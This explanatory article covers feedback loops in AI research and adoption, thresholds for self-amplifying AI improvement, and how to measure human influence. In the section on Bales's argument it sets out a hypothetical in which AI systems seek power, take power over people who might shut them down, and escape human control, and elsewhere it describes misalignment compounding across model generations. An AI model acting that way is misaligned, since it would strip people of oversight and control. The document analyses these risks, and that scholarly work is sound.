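# Thresholds, Irreversibility and Loss of Human Influence in AI Feedback Loops

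## How AI development and use can feed back on themselves

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do part of the work of building their successors, and the people and institutions that use AI often come to depend on it. In both cases, the results of one round affect the next. Some researchers argue that such a process can pass a threshold, a point at which its behaviour changes in kind. They argue that people might still live comfortably and make decisions after that point, but that these decisions would no longer affect the outcome.

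Some warn that people could lose control to AI, either slowly or quickly. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the American research organisation RAND, describes the slow version in the interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026). People hand over one decision after another, each time for a sensible reason, until AI has shaped every option they choose between and humans "would no longer be in charge". He thinks there may be no clear moment when this happens. The fast version concerns AI research itself. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that people could end up "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand". The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had long expected a fairly gradual transition. In September 2026 he said he saw "meaningful risk"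 of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

### Reinforcing and balancing loops

A feedback loop is a process whose output becomes one of its later inputs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write that most technologies are arguably part of such loops. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give computer chips as an example, since better chips run better tools for designing chips.

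A reinforcing loop amplifies a change in the same direction. For example, when a microphone is in front of its own loudspeaker, it picks up the sound, the amplifier makes it louder, and the microphone picks up the louder sound, which soon builds into a howl. A balancing loop counteracts a change. A thermostat turns the heating off when the room gets warm and on again when it cools, so the temperature stays near its setting.

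A reinforcing loop can fade instead of growing. When a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the amplifier is turned down, each pass returns a fainter sound than the last, and a cough into the microphone dies out. Only above a certain setting does each pass come back louder. The loop is then self-amplifying, meaning that a small gain in one cycle produces a larger gain in the next. Even then, the sound stops growing once the loudspeaker reaches its maximum volume. Most real processes contain loops of both kinds, and the balance between them can shift as the process goes on.

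### The research loop

To build a new AI model, researchers choose a question, write code, collect and filter data, test ideas on small models, read the results, and then train and test a large model. In the research loop, AI systems do some of this work, and the improved model helps with the next round. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI systems at the leading companies already write most of the research code, generate and filter training data, and supply the reward signal, which is the score that steers a model's behaviour in the later phase of its training.

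Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which more capable AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better systems. The workforce grows because a company can run many copies of a system, and each can work faster than a person. The loop runs fastest in software, since a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. It may differ from the older loop between chips and chip-design tools in how much of the next generation's development AI could do. As AI takes over more of the tasks, each advance in software speeds up a larger share of the process.

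Chan and colleagues name four of the frictions that slow this feedback loop. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones; in fields from agriculture to drug development, a steady rate of progress has required ever more research labour. Experiments need computing power and data, which may not grow as fast as the supply of AI researchers. Some tasks may be hard to automate. And some steps take time, such as training runs, which can last three months or more. Whether the loop amplifies itself depends on its strength relative to these frictions. Researchers express this relative strength as a recursive reproduction number. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the loop cannot yet sustain its own acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

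Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, holds that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. Suppose human review takes a tenth of the time in a research project. If AI made everything else instantaneous, the project would run only ten times faster. Halving the review time would raise that limit to twenty times. Pistillo and colleagues infer that each further step towards full automation brings a bigger speed-up than the one before, so keeping people in the process sacrifices more speed as the rest of it gets faster. A company competing with others therefore has a growing reason to remove the people whose work slows the feedback loop.

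### The deployment loop

In the deployment loop, using AI for a task changes the user, their employer or the market they work in, and that change makes AI more attractive the next time. For example, a translator who lets AI produce the first draft gets less practice. She then drafts more slowly and less well on her own, which makes the AI's drafts look better by comparison.

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) model this mathematically in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*. Each worker chooses to work alone or with AI. The benefit of working alone depends on the worker's skill, which grows with practice and decays with disuse. Working with AI gives a fixed benefit minus a penalty that grows as more people use it, because their outputs become alike and lose value. Workers tend to copy others who get a larger benefit.

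The penalty is a balancing loop, since popularity makes AI less rewarding. The decay of skill is a reinforcing one. In the simplest version of the model, which of them wins depends on the sign of

Γ = b(1 − η) − c,

where b is the value of fully skilled work without AI, η is the lowest level to which skill can fall on a scale that ends at 1, and c is the value that AI-assisted work loses when everybody uses AI. The term b(1 − η) is therefore what a worker's unaided output loses when skill falls all the way. In one of the paper's illustrations b is 1, η is 0 and c is 0.25, which makes Γ 0.75. Universal adoption would cost unaided work four times as much as it cost AI-assisted work, and adoption reinforces itself. If crowding cost more than lost skill, Γ would be negative and the two ways of working could coexist.

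The idea that automation erodes the skills of the people who supervise it is older than modern AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) takes it from Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that the more a system does, the less ready its operator is to step in when it fails. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) gives more recent cases. Endoscopists who used AI assistance for 12 weeks and then worked without it found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, at a 21 per cent lower rate. In a simulator, between 38 and 44 per cent of airline pilots who flew by hand for only five to fifteen minutes per flight failed basic tests of situational awareness.

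These cases bear on the first half of the loop, from use to lost skill. Even for this half, Frigerio and colleagues caution that most experiments with AI have been short and do not establish lasting loss. The tool's design also matters. In experiments they cite, people who received an explanation and had to reach their own decision learned from it, while people who received a recommendation made better decisions at the time but learned less. The second half of the loop, from lost skill to more use, is supported more by the models than by measurement. The loop could also run through institutions, which can reorganise themselves around AI until they need people less, a process some researchers call gradual disempowerment.

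The two loops are also connected. Staff at AI companies use AI themselves, and Pistillo and colleagues quote one company's admission that its teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". The economic models of Cunningham and colleagues include a loop in which AI raises output, and the extra output pays for the computing power and data used to build better AI.

### From Good's argument to *When AI builds itself*

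In 1951, Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism by which machines could surpass people in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which began from the view that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind (reproduced in Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*).

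The last step in Good's argument is the weak one, because a machine that can design a better machine may make one that is only slightly better, and the next improvement may be harder. If the first machine adds 10 units of ability to its successor, the second adds 5, the third 2.5 and so on, every machine is better than its maker, but the total gain never reaches 20. Cunningham and colleagues challenge Good's "unquestionably" more generally, arguing that diminishing returns or a bottleneck could prevent the explosion even after AI has taken over all the research.

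Good also treated the explosion and control as separate questions. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In an earlier lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) thought an explosion would clearly occur, but left open whether it would bring a utopia or the extermination of the human race.

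The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later, and Cunningham and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with popularising it in the 2000s and perhaps coining it. They also find that people use it inconsistently, with some applying it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement. A useful middle definition is AI systems improving their successors, with or without human help.

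The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, used the term "recursive self-improvement" more narrowly in June 2026. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reserves it for an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Favaro and Clark write that this has not happened and is not inevitable. They describe progress towards it in stages. Between 2021 and 2023 Anthropic's staff wrote the code themselves. They then copied short snippets from chatbots, and later gave whole files to coding agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. By 2026 agents were running code and passing hours of work to other agents. People's main advantage was still in choosing goals and judging which results to trust.

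The essay sketches three futures:

- **The trend stalls.** Research judgement may turn out not to come from larger training runs, or chips and energy may run short. Anthropic considers this unlikely.
- **Gains compound, with people directing.** AI does most of the development work while humans set research directions and judge results. Anthropic thinks its evidence points here.
- **AI systems build their successors.** Computing power then sets the pace, and people move mostly into oversight. Today's occasional cases of misalignment, in which a model pursues something other than what its developers intended, could compound from one generation to the next until people lose control. Models might also solve that problem better than people have.

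Anthropic sells these systems, and much of its evidence comes from its own staff and records, which is a reason to be careful with its view of which future is likely. The division between the futures does not depend on that view. In the second future, progress leads to further progress while people still decide its direction, so even a company that expects strong feedback distinguishes it from loss of control.

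### Three separate questions

Discussions of thresholds tend to conflate three questions: whether the loop amplifies itself, whether people lose influence, and whether they can regain any influence they lose. Influence here means the difference that people's available choices can make to what happens.

Suppose each AI model a company builds halves the time it takes to develop the next. Every training run needs the approval of a board, whose members understand the reports they receive and have twice refused. The loop is amplifying itself, but the board's choices still matter a great deal. Now suppose the reports become so technical that no member can tell a safe run from a dangerous one, while development continues at the same speed. The board can still vote, but it has lost an important part of its influence because its votes no longer depend on whether a run is safe. The speed of development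 doesn't show whether the board can recover that influence. The loss may last a few months if the company can hire people who understand the reports. It may last much longer if nobody has the expertise any more, or if a rival would go ahead whatever the board decided.

Work on the research loop supports treating self-amplification, irreversibility and loss of human influence as separate questions. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the loop as a property of the whole research system, including people, and finds that it can become self-amplifying while humans still play a substantial part. Amplification can also stop on its own once further progress gets hard enough. Pistillo and colleagues argue that the risk of losing control does not depend on an intelligence explosion, because companies can hand work and review to unreliable systems at any pace of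 progress.

The claim that a loss of influence is permanent also needs its own argument. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people who delegate decisions may still have effective rights over them, other options, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. They consider the loss permanent only when no realistic means of restoring human influence remain. But a loss can outlast its cause. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, studies a model much like that of Frigerio and colleagues. In this model, a temporary advantage for AI, such as a period of low prices, can leave a population relying on it after the advantage has disappeared, because users have by then lost the skill that would make working without it worthwhile.

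## What human influence over AI consists of

Influence is always over a particular outcome, and people can keep it over one outcome while losing it over another. For example, a board that cannot tell safe training runs from dangerous ones still has influence over whether a run happens, but very little over whether the runs it permits are safe.

How much influence people have depends on how much the results would differ across the options open to them. A company's safety team has some influence over a model's release if its objection would delay the release by a month, but none if the company would release the same model on the same day whatever the team advised. Disempowerment is a large loss of influence in this sense.

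### Influence and luck

People can get what they want without having influenced anything. The political theorist Brian Barry called this luck. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) sets out and criticises his account, in which an actor's luck is their chance of getting what they want without trying, and their decisiveness is how much trying improves that chance. Suppose two towns each want to keep out a data centre. The first has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding if it does nothing and a 92 per cent chance if it campaigns. The second town's chances are 20 and 70 per cent. The second town has far more influence over the result, even though it is less likely to get what it wants. Barry also thought that actors were more powerful the more opposition they could overcome, so a fair test has to include cases where others want something different.

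The comparison should start at the moment of choice and leave everything before it unchanged. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, show why with a man who prays for rain on exactly the mornings when rain is forecast. Rain usually follows his prayers and rarely comes without them. He still has no power over the weather, because on any given morning his praying makes no difference. Similarly, an oversight committee could have a record of projects being dropped after it objected, even if it objected only to projects the company had already decided to drop.

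People can have formal authority without influence. A constitutional monarch, for example, signs every law and by convention refuses none. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that people's authority over AI could likewise persist after their effective influence had gone. People can also understand something without being able to influence it, as astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second but cannot prevent it. Understanding helps people who do have influence to choose the option that serves their aims. Influence does not require taking part in the work. A director who writes none of a model's code may decide what the company builds, while an engineer who writes half of it may have no say.

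### Putting a number on it

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, proposes a measure for one person with an AI adviser. The person's power is the best result they can guarantee, whatever the adviser says:

W(x, ε) = max min V(x, ε).

Here x is the person's situation, ε is the share of their behaviour that follows the advice, and V is how good the outcome is for them. The maximum is over the person's own strategies and the minimum is over everything the adviser might say. Suppose a good decision is worth 1, a bad one is worth 0, and the person follows the advice 30 per cent of the time. A hostile adviser could spoil those decisions, so the person can guarantee an average of only 0.7. The guarantee is still 0.7 even if the actual adviser is excellent and the person scores 1 every time. This standard is severe because it gives a low score to anyone who relies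 heavily on a good doctor.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, count the goals a person could attain. With the setting they recommend, one person's power is

I = log₂ Σ C²,

where C is the chance of attaining a particular goal, marked down for delay, and the sum covers all the goals the person might have. Somebody who can pick any one of eight goals and be sure of attaining it scores 3. If each goal had only an even chance of success, the score would fall to 1, because squaring the chances rewards reliability. Nobody has to know what the person actually wants, which is an advantage if wants change. The score does depend on which goals are on the list and on a model of how people behave.

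### Control as setting and reaching goals

Discussions of losing control usually concern control of the AI itself, such as whether people can restrain a system or switch it off. In their primer *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) put people's ability to achieve their own aims ahead of their ability to dictate what other things do. A farmer with a great harvest will stay hungry if he cannot cook. A shepherd with a dog has meaningful control of the flock without commanding each sheep.

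They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, as long as the goals are not "a foregone conclusion". The last condition excludes goals that would be met whatever anyone did, such as the sun rising.

On this account, control has four requirements. First, people must be able to set goals and change them. Second, they need a control loop, which senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. A thermostat runs such a loop, but a person chooses the temperature. Third, they need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which the primer calls requisite variety. The payments company Klarna ran short of this capacity after replacing much of its customer-service workforce with AI. The AI handled routine queries quickly, but service in unusual cases got much worse, and the chief executive promised to rehire staff. Fourth, the goals of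 the parts must fit the goals of the whole. These goals conflicted in 2022, when Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline's policy did not allow.

Humanity has no central authority or agreed list of objectives. Chin and colleagues argue that its goals emerge from culture, markets and institutions, and occasionally become explicit, as in the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Their example of a working control loop is the response to the thinning ozone layer. People detected the damage, agreed to ban the chemicals that caused it (CFCs), and enforced the bans well enough for the layer to begin recovering. AI could interfere with humanity's control in several ways. Social media feeds that favour engagement affect which ideas spread, and so which goals emerge. Dependence on a few similar models could make many organisations fail in the same way at once.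 The primer cites an estimate that three companies supplied 88 per cent of the market for business access to language models in late 2025.

The ozone story is good evidence that people can change an outcome on a planetary scale, but weaker evidence that humanity acted as one agent. "Humanity decided" is shorthand for bargaining among governments, any of which could have chosen differently. Control in the primer's sense also requires more than influence. A campaign that raises the chance of a treaty from 5 to 20 per cent has influence, but it cannot reliably achieve its goal. People can therefore lose control of something well before they lose all influence over it.

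### Whose influence

According to the primer, any claim about control must specify who has it and at what level. Ingham and Kolodny show why this matters with an imaginary electorate in which 2,000,001 white voters always support white supremacy and 1,000,000 black voters always oppose it. The white voters as a group decide every result, because white supremacy would lose if they all switched sides, but no single voter of either colour can change the result.

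A group's influence can also be hard for its members to use. In another of their examples, a boss threatens to fire anyone who votes for a union, and nobody does. The workers as a group could still vote the union in, but it would be false to tell one frightened worker that she has the power to do so with the others. AI developers may face a similar problem if they could stop a dangerous line of research together but not alone. *Human empowerment in an AI society*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares such a situation to an arms race, in which all participants lose influence at once though none of them wanted that result.

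Influence can also move from many people to a few. Suppose an AI company needs 500 researchers to build a model, and any 50 of them could halt a project by refusing to work on it. AI agents then take over the research, and five executives direct them. The researchers lose nearly all their influence, while the executives gain influence because they no longer need the researchers' cooperation. Humans control the company both before and after, so checking only for human control would miss this change.

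This can happen without anybody intending it. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI assistant that reserves scarce meeting rooms for a manager so often that the rest of the team struggles to arrange its own work. They simulated grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could clear or block paths by moving boxes. They trained the assistant to increase the user's influence, then measured how much the bystander's actions affected what happened next, compared with their effect under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The bystander lost influence in 27 to 96 per cent of the grids, depending on the conditions. More capable assistants did not always do more damage, and the result depended heavily on the goal they had learned. The simulated bystanders could not change their strategy in response,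 as real colleagues would, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often this happens in offices.

Adding up everybody's influence can hide such a shift. Heitzig and Potham therefore combine individual scores with a formula that gives more weight to the people who have least:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where ξ sets the strength of the aversion to inequality. Take ξ as 1, and suppose that the manager and one colleague can each choose freely among eight meeting slots, which gives each a score of 3. After the assistant has made its bookings, the manager can choose among 32 slots and the colleague between two, for scores of 5 and 1. The total is 6 in both cases, but P falls from 2 to about 0.9. How much weight the weakest should get is an ethical choice, and the formula only makes it explicit.

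### Whether AI's gain must be people's loss

A simple argument holds that powerful AI implies disempowered humans:

1. AI systems will acquire great power.
2. Whenever one party gains power, another loses it.
3. So people will lose power.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales finds that the conclusion of this argument does not follow, because the argument uses "power" in two senses. Premise 1 is about power to do things. It rests on the idea that money, technology and other resources help with almost any goal, so AI systems with goals are likely to seek them. Premise 2 holds for illegitimate power over others, since nobody can dominate without someone being dominated, but it fails for power to do things. For example, a researcher who cures a cancer may become rich and able to do more, and the patients may become able to do more too.

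Bales then builds a better argument, which needs more premises:

1. Some AI systems will pursue goals, and people will not manage to make those goals respect human flourishing.
2. Power to do things helps with most goals, so these systems will seek it.
3. They will obtain it, because they will be capable and numerous and because people will hand them important tasks.
4. Power over people will help them further, since people can work for them and might otherwise shut them down.
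5. They will therefore take power over people and use it for their own ends.

Bales mostly assumes the first three premises to see what follows. The step from the fourth to the fifth has two weak points. First, AI systems would have to be strong enough to overpower people but still have something to gain from human labour or to fear from human resistance. He calls this range of capability the Goldilocks zone, and it may be narrow or not exist. Second, force would have to work better than trade. Nations often buy what they could try to seize, because war is costly and its outcome uncertain, and an AI system might have the same reasons to bargain.

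Outside the Goldilocks zone, AI systems could still take land, energy or other resources that people need, even if people were neither useful nor threatening to them. How bad this would be depends on the systems' goals. A system asked for one piece of advice on a share trade needs few resources, while one aiming to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, might keep acquiring them indefinitely.

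The kind of loss varies too. Bales distinguishes between domination, incapacitation (people lose the ability to build good lives) and disenfranchisement (humanity loses its say in where civilisation goes). Disenfranchisement could happen without the other two. In one of his scenarios, people keep most of the Earth and flourish there, but have no say in the civilisation that AI systems build across the rest of the galaxy.

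AI can therefore gain power without people losing any, unless both want the final say on the same decision or need the same scarce resource. Bales concludes that radical disempowerment follows fairly easily from the strongest assumptions about AI, but that the case for those assumptions is speculative and the matter is unsettled.

His argument covers only AI systems that actively seize power, but people can lose influence in other ways. The 500 researchers, for example, lost theirs to five other people. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without anything gaining it, as when a court receives so much AI-generated fake evidence that its judges can no longer do their job.

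### Three difficult cases

**An official may approve every AI recommendation without reading it.** Something close to this happened at Starbucks Korea in May 2026. On the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, the company launched a promotion for a tumbler it called a "tank", with a slogan that many people took as mockery of the country's democracy movement. According to reports that Chin and colleagues cite, an AI tool had produced the slogan. Seven people took part in the four-stage approval process, and some signed without opening the attachments. The slogan was reportedly added later and never sent for approval.

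Under this definition, staff who could have opened an attachment and objected had influence but did not use it. They had no influence over a slogan added after they had signed, however carefully they read. An overworked official may be somewhere between the two. If 400 recommendations arrive each day and each takes ten minutes to check, the official can check only 48 in eight hours. The official can still reject everything, but cannot pick out the bad recommendations among the other 352. A signature on every recommendation does not show which of these situations the official is in.

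**A public could stop an AI system but never wants to.** Suppose a referendum each year could shut the system down, and each year 90 per cent vote to keep it. The public still has influence even though it never uses the option to stop the system, because the system would stop if enough people voted the other way.

Accounts like Barry's run into difficulty when the AI system is itself the reason nobody wants to stop it. Lukes and Haglund object to such accounts partly because powerful actors can encourage beliefs that serve the powerful and harm the people who hold them. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that even an AI that faithfully does what people intend can change what they intend. In their simulations of simple learners, AI influence on values shifted the learners' goals drastically even when it was ten to a hundred times weaker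 than other influences. This shows that such a drift is possible, but not how fast it would happen to real people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with AI assistants, avoids the problem by defining disempowerment through outcomes, such as a distorted picture of reality, whether or not the person's capacities have diminished.

When an AI system changes the opinions of the people who vote on it, a counterfactual definition of influence can account for this by starting the comparison before their opinions changed. Suppose half the public opposes the system in January, but its news feed wins them over by June, when their votes still decide the outcome. If the feed would have produced the same vote whatever they had thought in January, then measured from January they had lost their influence. But if they were persuaded in the ordinary way, because the system was good, a bad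 system would have failed to convince them, so their judgement still affected the result.

**An AI system could serve a population well even if the population could not redirect it.** The computer scientist David Duvenaud describes something like this in an interview with Robert Wiblin. In his scenario, goods and services become cheap and excellent, and people enjoy luxury apartments while being "sort of disempowered", perhaps for a long time. In Barry's terms, they have a great deal of luck and no decisiveness. They may still influence their own lives, such as by choosing their friends and furniture, but they cannot influence the direction of their society.

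People disagree about whether they have lost something important. On one view that Bales discusses, power over somebody is not domination if it benefits them. The republican tradition in political philosophy holds that a person is unfree whenever someone else could interfere at will, even if nobody ever does. Oberman builds this idea into his measure, so it depends on the worst the adviser could do rather than on how well the adviser behaves. The difference would matter in practice if the system's behaviour changed or if people began to want something it did not provide, because this population would then have no way to correct it.

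## When self-improvement begins to amplify itself

The research loop is easier to express in equations than human influence is. In 2026, Burtsev modeled the loop using the mathematics of stability, and Cunningham and colleagues modeled it using the economics of growth. They worked independently and arrived at nearly the same threshold.

### Following an improvement around the loop

Burtsev's model uses a single measure of AI's research ability, x, which is based on the lowest cost of doing each of a fixed set of research tasks to a given standard. It measures how far those costs have fallen since the start. The scale is logarithmic, so equal increases in x represent equal percentage falls in cost.

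Suppose at first that AI gives researchers no help. The speed of progress is then

dx/dt = r f(x).

Here r is the scale of the research effort, including people, money and computing power. The function f(x) is the productivity of that effort, which falls as researchers use up the easier discoveries. Burtsev calls the rate of this fall "hardening" and writes it as σ. If σ is 2, an advance of 0.01 in x makes further research about 2 per cent less productive.

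Help from AI has the opposite effect. The recursive gain, a, measures how much more productive an advance in AI would make research if all of the extra ability reached it. With a at 5, the same advance of 0.01 would make research about 5 per cent more productive. In practice, some of the AI's code fails its tests, some ideas have to wait for available chips, and some results never make it into the next model. Burtsev writes χ, the Greek letter chi, for the fraction of the gain that remains after these losses. If χ is 0.6, research becomes only about 3 per cent more productive. This gain also comes after a delay, τ, because an improved system cannot do any research until it has been trained and tested.

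With all of this included, the equation becomes

dx/dt = r f(x) e^Φ,

where Φ adds up the surviving gains, χa, from all the progress made up to a time τ ago. Without any feedback Φ is zero, the last factor is 1, and the first equation returns.

To see whether the loop amplifies itself, imagine that a lucky discovery puts a laboratory slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Call this lead ξ. It changes over time according to

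dξ/dt = v [χa ξ(t − τ) − σ ξ(t)],

where v is the current speed of progress. The first term in the brackets is the extra help from AI, which depends on how large the lead was one delay ago. The second is the drag from having moved on to harder problems. If χa is larger than σ, the lead grows, and if it is smaller, the lead fades. The ratio of the two is the recursive reproduction number:

R = χa / σ.

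The threshold at which self-improvement begins to amplify itself is like the one for a disease's reproduction number. An outbreak grows when each case causes more than one new case on average, whether ten people are ill or ten thousand.

The speed v multiplies both terms, so it cannot change which is larger. A company that doubles its budget doubles both the help and the drag, so R does not change. The level of x matters only through its effect on χ, a and σ. A modest AI system could therefore be above the threshold if its work is quickly incorporated into its successor, and a highly capable one could be below it if most of its work fails review. Rapid progress is not evidence of self-amplification, since it may come from a large budget.

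### An amplifying phase that ends by itself

Take χ as 0.6, a as 5 and σ as 2/(1 − x), on a scale where x is 0 today and 1 at the limit of the current approach to building AI. Then

R = 0.6 × 5 × (1 − x)/2 = 1.5(1 − x).

At the start R is 1.5, because an advance of 0.01 brings 3 per cent more help and 2 per cent more difficulty. Research gets harder as x rises. When x reaches 1/3, σ has risen to 3, the increases in help and difficulty are equal, and R is 1. Beyond this point the loop no longer amplifies itself, even without any intervention. AI still contributes to research and keeps the ability it has gained, but the lead from a new discovery fades from one cycle to the next.

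It could start again, because the limit in this example applies to only one approach, and a new kind of architecture might move that limit. If somebody raised the limit from 1 to 2 just as x reached 1/3, σ would drop from 3 to 1.2 and R would jump to 2.5. Burtsev suggests that AI development could go through several such bursts, each ending when researchers have exhausted the latest approach.

The delay limits how fast a lead can grow. In one trip around the loop, the lead can multiply by at most R, which is 1.5 at the start of the example. If a trip takes half a year, the lead can grow to at most 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times its size in a year. As a continuous rate, this is ln(1.5)/0.5, or about 0.81 a year. More money can bring growth closer to this limit but not past it. When R is just above 1, amplification is slow, which is one reason a crossing could be hard to see.

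### How much difference a crossing makes

Burtsev ran the model with four strengths of feedback and compared them with a version without feedback. Hardening followed the formula in the example above, and the delay was always half a year. He let χ rise from 0.5 towards 1 as AI improved, assuming that better systems get more of their work through the pipeline. He placed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad competence, at x = 0.5, and superintelligence at x = 0.8. He then scaled the model's time so that, without feedback, AGI would take 24 years and arrive in 2050, close to the median answers in two surveys of experts.

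| Scenario | Gain a | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.00 | 96.00 | 72.00 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.35 | 74.13 | 52.79 |
| Weak amplification | 3 | 1.06 | 12.90 | 24.73 | 11.83 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.40 | 11.08 | 2.69 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

In the smooth scaling scenario, R stays far below the threshold of 1, but superintelligence still arrives about 22 years sooner than it would without feedback. In the weak scenario, R is above 1 only while x goes from about 0.11 to 0.30, well before AGI. In the rapid scenario, R stays above 1 until after superintelligence has arrived.

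Arrival times shorten steadily as feedback gets stronger, with no sudden jump when R passes 1. A system whose R peaks at 0.99 would follow almost the same path as one whose R peaks at 1.01. Small gains begin to amplify themselves above the threshold, but the practical importance of crossing it depends on how far R rises above 1 and how long it stays there.

The specific years deserve little weight, because Burtsev had no direct estimates of the gain, the hardening or the rise in χ, and chose values that would produce different kinds of behaviour. The finding that feedback shortens the later stages most, because its effects compound, is more likely to hold up under better measurement. Between the first and last rows of the table, the wait for AGI shrinks to about a fifth of its length, while the gap between AGI and superintelligence shrinks to less than a hundredth.

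### Laboratories that amplify each other

AI companies read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use some of the same tools, so a gain at one can help another. Suppose two laboratories pass on gains as follows. Each number is the share of a gain that returns in the next cycle, after accounting for research getting harder.

| | From a gain in A | From a gain in B |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A receives | 0.7 | 0.4 |
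| Laboratory B receives | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Each laboratory has an R of 0.7 on its own, so its gains fade, but the two together amplify their gains. If A makes a gain of 1, the next cycle brings 0.7 in A and 0.4 in B, a total of 1.1. The cycle after that brings 0.65 in A and 0.56 in B, a total of 1.21. The total grows by a tenth each cycle, so the pair's reproduction number, which mathematicians call the spectral radius of the matrix, is 1.1. A's lead over B shrinks from 1 to 0.3 and then to 0.09, even as the total grows.

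Burtsev compares three larger networks, starting from the weak scenario above. In the first, closed laboratories share little, and the strongest starts with an R of exactly 1. In the second, laboratories exchange ideas freely, and each has an R below 1 on its own. In the third, rival blocs spend more but learn from each other slowly.

| Network | Research effort | Delay in years | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
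|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.40 | 16.53 |
| Open exchange | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.75 | 12.58 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 | 8.97 | 13.42 |

The competing blocs reach AGI first because they spend more, but the open network reaches superintelligence first despite making the least effort. These figures, like the earlier ones, are illustrative. The result about pairs is more robust because it requires only enough sharing. It means that an inspector who measured each company separately could find them all below the threshold even though the industry as a whole was above it.

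### The same threshold in economic terms

Cunningham and colleagues begin with algorithmic efficiency, A. If A doubles, a company can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Raising A affects the pace of new discoveries in two ways. Directly, past discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder to find. The indirect effect is the core feedback loop, in which greater efficiency produces more capable models that then help with the research.

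The strength of each step is an elasticity, the percentage by which an output changes when an input rises by 1 per cent. In simpler notation than the paper's, let s be the elasticity of discovery to efficiency along the direct route. Let q be the elasticity of capability to efficiency, and p the elasticity of discovery to capability. Progress then accelerates without any more people or chips if

s + p × q > 1.

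The threshold is 1 because growth is measured as a percentage of A. When A has doubled, new discovery each year must more than double for the growth rate to rise.

If s is 0.3, p is 0.5 and q is 0.8, the total is 0.7, which is below the threshold. Doubling A then multiplies yearly discovery by 2^0.7, or about 1.62. Because the base has doubled, a growth rate of 50 per cent a year falls to about 41 per cent. If AI becomes twice as useful in research, p rises to 1 and the total to 1.1. Doubling A then multiplies yearly discovery by about 2.14, so the growth rate rises from 50 to nearly 54 per cent, and the next doubling raises it again.

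The condition can also take the form

pq / (1 − s) > 1.

The numerator of Burtsev's ratio, χa, is the strength of the feedback through AI, and the denominator, σ, is the rate at which growth would slow without that feedback. The ratio is 0.57 and 1.14 in the two cases above.

The economic loop, in which AI's earnings pay for more chips and data, can make up for a shortfall in the core loop. Under the paper's simplifying assumptions, the contributions of the two loops can be added together, so a core loop at 0.57 would need another 0.43 from the economic loop before progress accelerated. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly than the core one.

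### What can weaken the loop

The elasticities can change, so a loop above the threshold may fall below it when AI makes one part of research plentiful and another part becomes scarce.

Labour is scarce if AI can write code and run experiments but is poor at judging which results matter. Researchers then have more and more results to assess, and each further gain in AI's coding ability does less for discovery, which corresponds to a lower p in the economic model.

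**Computing power** can have the same effect. A company with ten times as many ideas and the same number of chips can test only as many ideas as before, unless each test needs less computing power. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, but some algorithms help only in large models, so better algorithms would bring less and less improvement if computing power stopped growing.

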